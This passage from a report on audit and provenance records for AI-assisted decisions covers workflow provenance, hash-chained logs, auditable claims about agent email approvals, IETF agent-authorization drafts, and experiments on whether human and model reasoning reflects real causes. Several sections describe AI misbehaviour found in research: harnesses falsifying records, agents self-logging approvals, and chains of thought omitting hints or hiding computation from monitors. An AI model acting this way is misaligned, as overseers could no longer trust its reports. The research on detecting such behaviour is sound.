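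PROV-DfA can also record some calculations that did not run. If a user removes part of the input data, the database keeps the removed data, marks it as deleted, and links the user's action to the calculations that would otherwise have run. This is possible because the workflow defined those calculations in advance.

PROV-DfA's mapping to PROV wrongly uses `wasInformedBy` to connect a changed value to the user's action. In PROV, that relation connects two activities, so a checker that followed the PROV constraints would infer that the value was both an entity and an activity, and would reject the record. The developers could easily fix this by using `wasGeneratedBy` instead, so the error doesn't undermine the general approach.

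*Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows* (2019) presents DfAdapter, a tool that stores users' steering actions with the rest of a workflow's provenance. A user consulted the stored changes while steering a run and concluded that tuning certain parameters had allowed it to finish successfully, although a comparison within one run doesn't rule out other causes.

### Conversations, corrections and rejected suggestions

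Office workers are more likely to steer a model by talking to it. *LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026) proposes documenting the whole conversation behind a piece of work, including corrections, accepted and rejected suggestions, sources and checks.

In the prototype, a user pastes in a conversation, and a language model scores it from 0 to 100 on qualities such as how clearly the person directed the work. It also assigns one of five labels: A to D range from minimal AI assistance to mostly AI production, and E means insufficient traceability.

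Bousmah applied it to conversations from 19 engineering students, with 462 turns in total. The average scores were 86.8 for human direction, 81.9 for prompt quality, 77.1 for traceability of the final output and 72.8 for auditability. Fourteen conversations received label C, for joint production by the student and the AI. Three received B, for AI-assisted work under human direction, and two received A.

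These figures are weak evidence of how the students worked, because nobody compared the scores with independent human ratings. One single-turn conversation scored 100 for human direction, 10 for auditability and 0 for traceability, and was labelled A, although E seems the obvious choice. Bousmah acknowledges that the method also misses deleted messages, the use of other AI tools and edits made outside the conversation.

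Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, record more of what surrounds a conversation. Their Human–AI Interaction Description Language (HAIDL) represents each exchange as

*I* = ⟨*M*, *R*, *P*, *A*, *F*, *C*, *L*⟩

where *M* is information about the record, *R* is the user's request and the state of the work when they made it, *P* is the prompt sent to the model, *A* is the answer, *F* is the user's feedback, *C* is the problem they were working on, and *L* describes the model. The request and the prompt are separate because software often adds material to what the user typed.

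HAIDL also separates observations from conclusions. When a student asks for help just after their program produces an error, a rule classifies the exchange as "error recovery". Anyone who doubts the label can inspect the error and the rule. In the housing office, the forty seconds would be an observation, and "the manager did not review the file" would be a conclusion under a stated rule, which the manager could dispute.

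Taufer and colleagues tested the system in a university course with 35 students and four programming assignments. The test produced 140 student-assignment pairs and about 800 exchanges. Half the class had access to the assistant for two assignments, and the other half had access for the other two.

In 37 pairs, the student had access to the assistant but never used it. The AI log alone can't show whether these students were doing well or were stuck, so Taufer and colleagues also examined the students' notebooks (documents that combine code with its results). They classified 23 pairs as self-sufficient and 17 as disengaged and struggling. The total is 40 rather than 37, apparently because they included a few students who had used the assistant a little. In another 26 pairs, students used the assistant when they weren't supposed to have access.

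The classification depends on a rough measure of performance, the share of code sections that ran without an error. Code can run and still give the wrong answer, so some of the self-sufficient students may have had wrong answers without realizing it. The number of exchanges correlated only weakly (0.12) with the number of sections that ran without an error. Taufer and colleagues do not claim that the assistant improved learning.

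Recording added little overhead, at most 25 milliseconds per request, and the median record took up 4.53 kilobytes. Taufer and colleagues note that neither OpenTelemetry's conventions nor PROV-AGENT records the user's assessment of a response or what the user does next. HAIDL has a field for feedback, but they don't report how often students filled it in. Without explicit feedback, a reader has to infer from later edits whether the user accepted or rejected a response, which is difficult if the user stops working.

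### How much of an edit to keep

When a scientist changes a tolerance, the old and new numbers fully describe the change. Text is more complicated. Suppose the model's summary for the tenant contains this paragraph:

> The tenant lives alone. Income is above the limit. Rent is paid on time.

The officer changes it to this:

> The tenant lives alone. Income is well above the limit for one person. Rent is paid on time.

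Suppose also that the officer first typed "but the January payslip is lower" after the word "limit" and deleted it half a minute later.

| What the office keeps | What a reader can learn | What the reader cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| The final text | What the manager could read | Whether a person or a model wrote any of it |
| Both versions and the difference between them | The officer added "well" and "for one person" | That the officer had mentioned the payslip |
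| Every keystroke | The officer mentioned the payslip and then deleted the remark | Why the officer deleted it, and whether the officer thought of the words that remain |

Comparing versions gives different answers about authorship depending on the unit of comparison. The officer added four of the final paragraph's 18 words, or 22 percent. If the software compares whole sentences instead, it attributes all nine words of the middle sentence to the officer, which is half the paragraph. Neither percentage measures the importance of the edits, since the single word "well" could make a doubtful refusal look obvious.

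The unchanged sentences are also ambiguous. The officer may have checked that the tenant lives alone, or may never have read that sentence. In either case, a comparison attributes the words to the model but can't show whether the officer adopted them.

For this tenant, the keystrokes are the best evidence, because they suggest that the officer knew about the lower payslip. But the officer may have opened another tenant's payslip by mistake and then corrected the error. Keystrokes don't establish who composed a sentence either, because an officer who retypes a chatbot's sentence from a phone leaves the same trace as one who writes their own. Staff who know that the office records every keystroke might also start drafting elsewhere, making the record less complete.

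A housing office would probably do best to keep the model's original text, each version the officer saves, and the exact version the manager approves. It should also mark pasted passages, because comparing versions would otherwise attribute another model's words to the officer. These records would not include the deleted remark about the payslip, but the office would avoid monitoring employees' every hesitation.

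### From a graph to a letter

The tenant is unlikely to want a graph, even a complete one. The UK's PLEAD project worked on turning provenance into explanations for people affected by automated decisions. King's College London's *Provenance-based Explanations for Automated Decisions* demonstrates the approach with a loan, a credit card application and a school application. The loan scenario was a collaboration with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

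*A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes the method for the credit card and school cases. A legal or other expert first lists what the organization has to explain and writes example sentences. Engineers then work backwards from these to determine what data the record must contain.

For a credit card refusal, one sentence should tell the applicant which records affected their credit score. The engineers first write PROV templates with blanks, such as one stating that a certain record came from a certain data provider. The bank's software logs the values for the blanks when it makes a decision. A query starts at the decision and follows derivations back to the credit records. Finally, a sentence plan specifies the grammar and the places for the query's results. The output can be a sentence like this:

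> Your credit score was impacted by your salary and a late payment.

The same plan can produce "the borrower's credit score" for bank staff. Huynh and colleagues chose this method over generative AI because explanations required by law must not mislead, and a generative model may produce false statements.

A fixed grammar prevents invented sentences, but the sentence is only as accurate as the graph. The query follows derivation chains of any length, so it treats derivation as transitive, although PROV does not. The word "impacted" also implies an effect that is assumed in the templates and not measured for each applicant. The applicant can't learn from the sentence whether the bank would have approved the card without the late payment. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a system could simulate such alternatives, and they leave explaining the scoring model's inner workings to other methods.

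In the school case, an education authority allocates places by matching parents' preferences with each school's criteria. Parents normally learn which school their child will attend but little about why, and many call the authority after the offers go out. The project aimed to produce letters that explain how the child's circumstances affected the decision.

The evaluation mainly measured engineering work. The credit card case needed 34 sentences and the school case 12. Huynh and colleagues estimate that the school sentences took 3.2 working days, or about two hours each. The credit card sentences took about 6.5 hours each, but that includes some of the time spent building the shared software. The estimates are based on when the project's files were changed and what share of their time the engineers spent on the project. All three engineers co-wrote the paper, so a team new to the method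 might well be slower. The figures exclude the legal analysis and the work of connecting the service to a real decision system.

Both systems ran on simulated decisions and fictitious data. The team also showed explanations to eight staff at a credit agency and four in a school admissions team, who were very positive about their usefulness. The group included no refused applicants or disappointed parents. Staff are better able to judge whether a letter might reduce telephone calls than whether it would help a parent find a mistake.

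The project's engineers had to revise their templates, queries or sentence plans 13 times, sometimes because the provenance lacked information that a sentence needed. Drafting the sentences first can reveal such gaps earlier. If the housing office had begun with the sentence "We compared your three most recent payslips", it would have discovered before refusing anyone that no step in its process made that comparison.

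### Testing whether the record helps

A working prototype shows that software can capture certain events and answer queries about them, but not that auditors who use it reach better conclusions. *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* (Aryan and Ekaputra, 2026) treats these as separate questions in its evaluation of an AI agent that repairs software.

The system records refusals as well as completed actions. In one example, the agent tries to run a command that a policy forbids. The entry has the status "blocked" and includes the reason, the policy's identifier and the decision to deny the action. A query can retrieve every blocked action in a run. The system can also record who approved or denied a risky action, although PROV has no terms for such approvals and denials.

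Aryan and Ekaputra ran one small repair task 15 times, and the agent succeeded every time. Median query times were between 13 and 31 milliseconds. They have not yet tested how accurately the queries reconstruct what happened, or whether the queries help developers find faults faster.

They plan to test the second question by giving people the same runs as ordinary text logs and as explanations from the graph, and measuring how quickly and accurately the readers diagnose the problem. A housing office could test its records similarly, by giving auditors past cases with known faults. It should also include cases without faults, because a detailed graph might lead auditors to see problems that aren't there.

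## What a log can prove about approvals and completeness

Even an auditor who reads a record correctly depends on whoever wrote it to have written the truth. Suppose a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its AI agent sends, and the agent's log has an approval beside every email. If the agent wrote those approvals itself, the log alone can't prove that a person approved any email.

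### Making the statement checkable

The firm's statement doesn't give a period or define an approval. One reader might accept a click in a chat window, while another might insist on a formal permission. The European Union's logging duty for high-risk AI doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't specify which records a given claim needs. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if somebody has fixed four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

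- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, meaning which findings lead to which verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails Zhao's test regardless of what the log contains. Zhao adapted the test from professional auditing, where an auditor asks before accepting certain engagements whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

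In Zhao's constructed case, the firm's statement becomes the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires a *grant*, a permission issued by separate software called an authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

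| Record | Writer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | What the agent reports having sent |
| Grant log | The authorization server | What a signed-in person approved, and when |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway | What left the firm |

The claim is narrower than the original statement, so a customer who had read only the statement might have expected more. The claim excludes emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

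Zhao allows three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one email in its scope broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every such email, and each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

The housing office could similarly claim that a manager approved every refusal letter it posted in March. The company that prints and posts the letters could supply the delivery log. The approval that took forty seconds would comply, because this policy requires the manager to approve the letter but not to read the file.

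### What a hash chain protects

Firms often offer a signed, hash-chained log as proof that their audit trail is trustworthy. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is the hash function. As a toy example, let the hash function multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry, and keep the last two digits. Suppose the log contains three approvals that lasted 12, 40 and 25 seconds, and the chain starts from zero.

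| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 40 seconds | 7 × 12 + 40 = 124 | 24 |
| 25 seconds | 7 × 24 + 25 = 193 | 93 |

Suppose somebody changes the 40 seconds to ten minutes. The calculation gives 7 × 12 + 600 = 684, so the hash should be 84, but the log has 24. If the forger changes the 24 to 84 as well, the third hash should be 13 instead of 93. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later hash. With this toy function, an approval of 140 seconds would give the same hash as one of 40. Real hash functions produce much longer values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

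The chain cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the manager approved another letter between the second and third entries and the software failed to log it, the hashes would still be 12, 24 and 93 because the calculation would have the same inputs.

A log's owner can also remove an entry and rebuild the chain. Without the second approval, the last calculation becomes 7 × 12 + 25 = 109, so the hashes are 12 and 09. This shorter chain is consistent. A digital signature doesn't help if the owner holds the signing key, because the owner can sign the new chain too.

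The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash that an outside party keeps. If an external auditor had received the hash 93 at the end of the day, a log ending in 09 would not match. The checkpoint would also reveal that someone had cut off the last entry, which requires no recalculation. But it cannot protect an entry that the owner removed before the auditor received the hash, so hourly checkpoints leave less time for tampering than monthly ones.

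In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a hash chain against a dishonest writer. They added the chain to aider, a harness (a program that runs AI agents and usually writes their records), and made aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification, but a separate record of the traffic between aider and the model exposed all 28 falsehoods.

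Omissions also happen without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per model reply. If a reply contains more than one, SWE-agent rejects it and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found records that looked complete but were missing tool calls, for this or one similar reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

### Five states of the evidence

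Zhao applies the March claim to five invented states of the evidence, labelled A to E.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but contains no emails, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim about March is true.

In State B, all three logs show the same recipient and attachment hash for an email. The authorization server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. This email complied with the policy, but the auditor would need the same match for every other delivery in March before calling the claim supported.

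In State C, the agent emailed a document to a press address on 6 March. Its log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface but no reference to a grant. The gateway confirms the delivery. The authorization server's log is complete for the relevant period and has no matching grant, so this one email contradicts the claim.

The user may well have clicked "yes" and meant it. A person may therefore have approved this email in the everyday sense, and the firm's original statement could be true even though the precise claim is false. The click does not count as approval under P-7, which requires a grant for this recipient and this attachment.

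In state D, an email's log entry names no grant and lacks the identifier that links entries in different logs. The firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A grant may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

A lost hour could also undermine the finding in State C. P-7 allows people to approve documents in advance, so a grant for the press email could be older than the email. If the missing hour fell within the period when somebody could have issued that grant, the auditor could no longer rule out that it was issued. Zhao avoids the problem by stipulating that the log is complete for that period, but a real auditor would have to establish that it is.

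In state E, the log lists three emails and the gateway lists four. The authorization server has no grant for the fourth email, but this is another violation only if the agent sent it, because the claim covers only the agent's emails. A person may have used the same account, so the verdict stays undecidable until another record identifies the sender. Zhao suggests having the gateway record which program sent each message.

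### Why support needs more than a verified log

Zhao proves that, in a simple model, no auditor can soundly call such a claim supported unless the evidence meets three conditions. The model makes these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it write their own records. They may leave out an action, but they never record one that did not happen.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the agent's team cannot alter those records.
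- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's owner.

Each proof compares two possible versions of March that leave exactly the same records, with the claim true in one and false in the other. An auditor who applies a fixed rule to the records must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so only "undecidable" is safe.

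Coverage requires evidence that rules out unrecorded violations. Suppose the auditor reads only the agent's log, and every email in it has a valid grant. The log would be the same if the agent had also sent an unapproved email and left it out, so the log alone cannot support the claim that every email was approved. An independent log kept by a gateway that every email must pass through would include the omitted email. The auditor should compare the two logs to find both emails that the agent omitted and emails that it logged but the gateway never delivered.

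Independent records must also tie each approval to the details that determine the action's effect. When only the agent records an approval, its log for March could be identical even if nobody had approved anything. The same problem arises if the grant names the recipient but not the attachment, because the person might have approved a different document.

In the housing office, an entry reading "case 41 approved" would not show whether somebody had edited the letter after the approval. Including the letter's hash in the approval would expose such an edit. But managers can't tell from a hash which letter they are approving, so the office would also have to ensure that the screen displayed the same letter that the software hashed.

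The auditor has to test completeness separately from integrity. The hash chain, the signature and even an outside checkpoint cover only the entries the agent submitted, so all three checks would succeed in both versions of March.

Contradicting the claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. One email that certainly falls within the claim's scope is enough if the grant log is complete and contains no grant for it, even if many other records are missing. Lost records can therefore prevent an organization's claims from being supported, but losing such an email or part of the grant log can also prevent a contradiction.

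The assumption that the agent's team never invents an action is unrealistic, as the falsified aider records show. The three conditions would still be necessary without it, because dropping it only adds possible versions of what happened in March for an auditor to rule out. But an auditor could wrongly find a contradiction if the agent logged an unapproved email that never left the firm, so it would be wise to confirm delivery with the gateway. The assumption about accounts would fail in any office where managers share passwords.

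Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that a claim is true. For example, an agent might send outside mail through a second service that bypasses the gateway. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real or simulated records. Zhao says a suitable test would start with complete records that contain known violations, remove parts of the records, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

Zhao accepts that even perfect records leave out what the approver understood, so they would not prove fidelity, in Brandes's sense, about the grounds for a refusal. Zhao also warns that requiring separate approval for every action may encourage automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, and points out that an approval for a clearly defined batch can still be checked. Experiments are needed to find out how carefully people approve things.

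### The drafts at the IETF

Engineers are trying to write similar requirements into internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the protocols computers use to communicate. People propose specifications to it as Internet-Drafts, which expire within six months unless updated or replaced. The word "must" in a draft creates no legal duty.

The draft closest to adoption, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), deals with approvals and describes how agents can use existing standards for identity and permissions. An IETF working group adopted the draft, and in September 2026 a working-group version called the AI Identity Management System replaced it. Under the July text, confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent must bind them to a grant. Zhao quotes the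 same rule from the September version.

To meet this rule, the authorization server can send a notification to the user's phone, where the user approves or refuses the request without revealing a password to the agent. Kasselman and colleagues note that the existing protocol for this is poorly suited to agents that need confirmation partway through a task.

The draft also lists the minimum contents of an audit record, including the agent, the user it acts for, the action requested, the authorization decision and the time. Zhao points out that the list omits details such as an email's recipient. An organization could therefore record everything on the list and still be unable to show that a person had approved sending a particular document to a particular address.

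Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a wider system, in which users, agents and outside services each record their own part of an interaction. A shared identifier links four types of record:

| Type | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals |
| Action | What happened at the point where an action took effect |
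| Delegation | Who passed which authority to whom |
| Authorization transition | How permissions changed over time |

An independent auditing service signs the records and registers them in a transparency log. The log only allows additions and issues receipts, so it works much like an outside checkpoint. Services record each request as they received it, so auditors can compare those records with the agent's account. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if the operators in all the roles collude.

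The current version, 01, dates from 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. Unlike the May version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, it lets each agent's operator keep the audit store. This may be easier to set up, but Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that it requires more trust in the operator.

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a common file format for an agent's conversations. Version 01, of 31 August 2026, has separate entry types for the user's messages, the model's replies, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events. In the February version, the main container can also include a record of which files changed and who changed them. A signature protects the finished record.

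The first of the draft's seven goals is to assure readers that the recorded conversation is the one that took place. A signature alone cannot do this, because the software could leave out a reply before signing. The reasoning entries may also be misleading, since Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions.

The auditing architecture and the conversation format are still proposals by individuals, and no working group has adopted them. In May 2026, Kühlewind asked the IETF to hold a session on forming a working group for this subject (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Kühlewind named supporters at Ericsson and Microsoft and expected about 100 people to attend. The IETF declined the request on 6 July. A housing office that bought software built to either proposal today might have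 to change its record formats later.

### Who would keep the second record

Few developers of agent software provide an independent record. Dai and colleagues had a language model search the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. It found none. A model from another company also found none and agreed with the first on fifteen of the sixteen individual verdicts. Three frameworks had an append-only log, but each framework wrote its own log.

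An organization can add such a record with modest amounts of code and storage. The outside ledger that Dai and colleagues built logs traffic with the model, the programs that the agent starts and the files it changes. The core software has about 230 lines of code, and each new record format needs another 15 to 26. In one set of tests, the ledger used 2.78 times as much storage as the records it checked, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the ledger kept every version. Without that duplication, it would have used 1.08 times as much.

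Comparing the ledger with the harness's records gives an auditor a useful check. In tests with rules fixed in advance, it exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tests used software tasks of at most seven minutes, so they don't show how much an office would have to spend on this check for a process that lasts weeks and involves several people.

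It is harder to decide who should hold the ledger. In Zhao's case, the firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log. Both are separate from the team that runs the agent, but all three work for the same firm. If a senior manager could order all three to change their records, an outside auditor would have little reason to treat those records as independent.

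Outside companies may already have suitable records. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched their ledger exactly. For the refused subsidy, a provider's copy could show whether the recent payslips had reached the model, even if the housing office had deleted its own log. The copy would not show what the manager did, so the office would still need an independent record of approvals. The office would also have to find out how long the provider keeps its copies.

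Every additional copy puts personal information at risk. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limit access to them and how long it keeps them. For the housing office's claim, the printing company could keep each letter's hash, case number and posting date, but not its text. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise want transparency logs to be able to hold a hash in place of a conversation, but caution that even the hash reveals that an interaction took place and when. The identifiers that let an auditor connect records from different services can also let others follow a person's activity across those services.

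Tenants hold independent evidence too. A genuine refusal letter with no matching entry in the office's log would show that the log was incomplete. But a single tenant can't tell how many other letters are missing from the log, so somebody would have to collect letters from many tenants or compare the office's log with the printing company's.

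## Experiments on whether records match what shaped the decision

An independent log can prove that a manager approved a letter, but not why. Checking a recorded reason requires knowing the real cause by other means, and in an ordinary office nobody knows it. Researchers therefore supply the cause themselves. They put a hint in a question, swap an outcome or plant an error in a draft, then compare the effect of that change with the reasons and approvals that people and models record.

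### The reasons people give

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a test in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what causes their judgments, and offer a plausible reason instead.

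The stocking experiment shows that the shoppers' reasons were wrong for the group, but it can't show that any particular shopper's reason was wrong. A quarter of the shoppers would have picked the pair on the right by chance alone, and nobody can tell which ones they were.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individual reasons. They showed participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87 percent of the swaps at the time, and 70 percent remained undetected after the experiment. This failure to notice the swap is called *choice blindness*. Some participants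 justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had.

*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerized replication in Singapore, found a similar result. Participants noticed 16.9 percent of swaps at the time. Their false explanations also shifted their preferences towards the face they thought they had chosen, although the shift lasted minutes rather than days.

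The main objection is that people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4 percent of the swaps immediately. After the researchers explained the trick, participants picked out many of the others from a sheet of all the pairs, which brought the total to 92.1 percent. The explanation may have helped some people work out a mismatch they had missed, but 30 of the 41 had mentioned the changed pictures before hearing it. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including when they said nothing. A second experiment with 23 people and photographs of faces also found that participants noticed swaps without reporting them.

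This objection matters less to somebody who relies on a written record, because the recorded reason was false whether participants missed the swap or merely cooperated. Ten participants reported no swaps during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for pictures they had not chosen. An officer who recommends "ask for more papers" and then finds "refuse" in the form might likewise assume that the system is right and write the justification it requires.

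Reading the reasons more closely may not help either. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* cites earlier comparisons that found no significant difference between the language people used to explain real choices and swapped ones, including in how certain, specific and emotional it was.

People's memory of the original choice is often better than their explanation of it. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) asked 88 people to rate faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. Participants missed the alteration in nearly 41 percent of trials. But when told that some ratings had been changed and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating only 3 percent of the time. An investigator might therefore learn more by asking the officer "What did you recommend?"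 than by asking for an explanation of the outcome on file.

All these experiments involve quick, low-stakes choices. A housing officer who has studied a file for an hour probably has better grounds for explaining the decision. The experiments show that a fluent, sincere-sounding reason can be false, but they don't show how often this happens in offices.

### The reasons models write

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like an ideal decision record because the model writes it before the decision. To test whether it reports what shaped the answer, researchers ask a model a question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

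In 2025, Anthropic found that when its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't simply being brief.

The result also depends on which text an office keeps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). The reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.9 percent of cases, but the final answer did so in only 32.9 percent. In 55.4 percent of cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. An office that saved only the answers would have no record of the hint in those cases.

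Young (2026) argues in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that these percentages vary with the method used to classify the reasoning, so no single figure is a fixed property of a model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that leaving out the hint doesn't prove the reasoning is unfaithful. When models had a larger budget for reasoning and answering, they mentioned the hint up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. Hints could also change the reasoning, and through it the answer, without being mentioned. An auditor might then see real steps towards the answer but not the hint that influenced them.

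*Lie to Me* (2026), a study of 41,832 runs, found that reasoning acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. This is a problem for offices, where a senior colleague's opinion is a more likely influence than improperly obtained information.

Most of these experiments put the hint in the user's question, but in the housing office it would more likely be in the file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two locations in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, 5,000 prompts with a cue about the user's preferences, such as their politics. The cue was either in the user's message or in material that a tool had returned, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as an email chain, from which the model had to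 infer the preference.

A passing mention did not count. The reasoning had to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. The share of all answers that followed the cue without any such statement is

*u* = *f*(1 − *v*)

where *f* is the share of answers that followed the cue, and *v* is the share of those for which the reasoning recorded the decision. If 50 answers in 100 follow the cue and the reasoning records this for 30 of them, *u* is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

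All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. Unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. So if an earlier caseworker's emails in the tenant's file expressed many doubts about the tenant, a summarizer might adopt those doubts without recording it.

Gema and colleagues tested one possible fix, which was to instruct models to attribute everything to its source. The instruction narrowed the gap in unrecorded influence between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because unrecorded influence from user messages increased. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning made little difference.

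Another model did the scoring in this study, and a second scoring model gave higher values of *v* but the same overall pattern. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm position without the cue. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that the cue caused the answers that followed it.

### Why hard steps leave better traces

Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which is worrying because organizations want to use AI for hard work. Later experiments suggest that this depends on whether the question or the hint is hard. A model can copy the answer from a simple hint without writing anything about it, however difficult the question, but it usually needs written reasoning to work out a hint that is hard to understand.

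METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether models' written reasoning shows what shaped their answers in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models math problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues only required reading a number, while others required solving a puzzle in an email. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. The reasoning plausibly hid both the use of the clue and the steps for working it out in only three of these runs.

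METR also gave a separate model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The separate model correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs with a clue and 96.2 percent of those without. It did almost as well on simple clues that the first model often did not acknowledge in its reasoning. So a skilled reader can learn something from reasoning that is incomplete or partly false. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually ignored the clues unless METR used an unnatural prompt that pushed it to use them, so these rates might not hold for a model that is influenced without such a prompt.

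Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found the same contrast in 11 newer models. Simple hints gave the wrong answer outright, while complex hints encoded it, for example as the letter (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C.

Simple hints increased the share of answers that matched the hint without mentioning it. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for two of the models to 38 points for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that followed the hints generally wrote out the decoding. This doesn't show that the models were more honest about complex hints, since they may have ignored many of them because decoding took effort.

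In the housing office, the chain of thought would therefore be a better record of some influences than of others. A model working out a yearly income from 12 irregular payslips would probably write down the sums, and an auditor could see which payslips it had included. But a line in the file reading "probably over the limit" could influence the summary without appearing in the reasoning.

The boundary between these cases moves as models improve. Dhoot and Hao found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing out any steps, which most of the other models could not. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models meaningless filler text in place of reasoning. The filler gave the models room for more computation, but an auditor could not tell from it what they had computed. On one task, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 61.7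 to 91.7 percent, although limits on how outsiders can use that model may have skewed the comparison. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 51.0 to 61.7 percent.

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Developers of many recent closed models also release only a summary of the reasoning, so an office that uses such a model can't keep the original. It would be unwise to design a record system that relies on chains of thought staying as informative as they were in 2025.

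### What passes a human review

An approval records that a person reviewed an AI's work. To test how reliable such reviews are, researchers usually plant errors in the work and count how many the reviewers miss.

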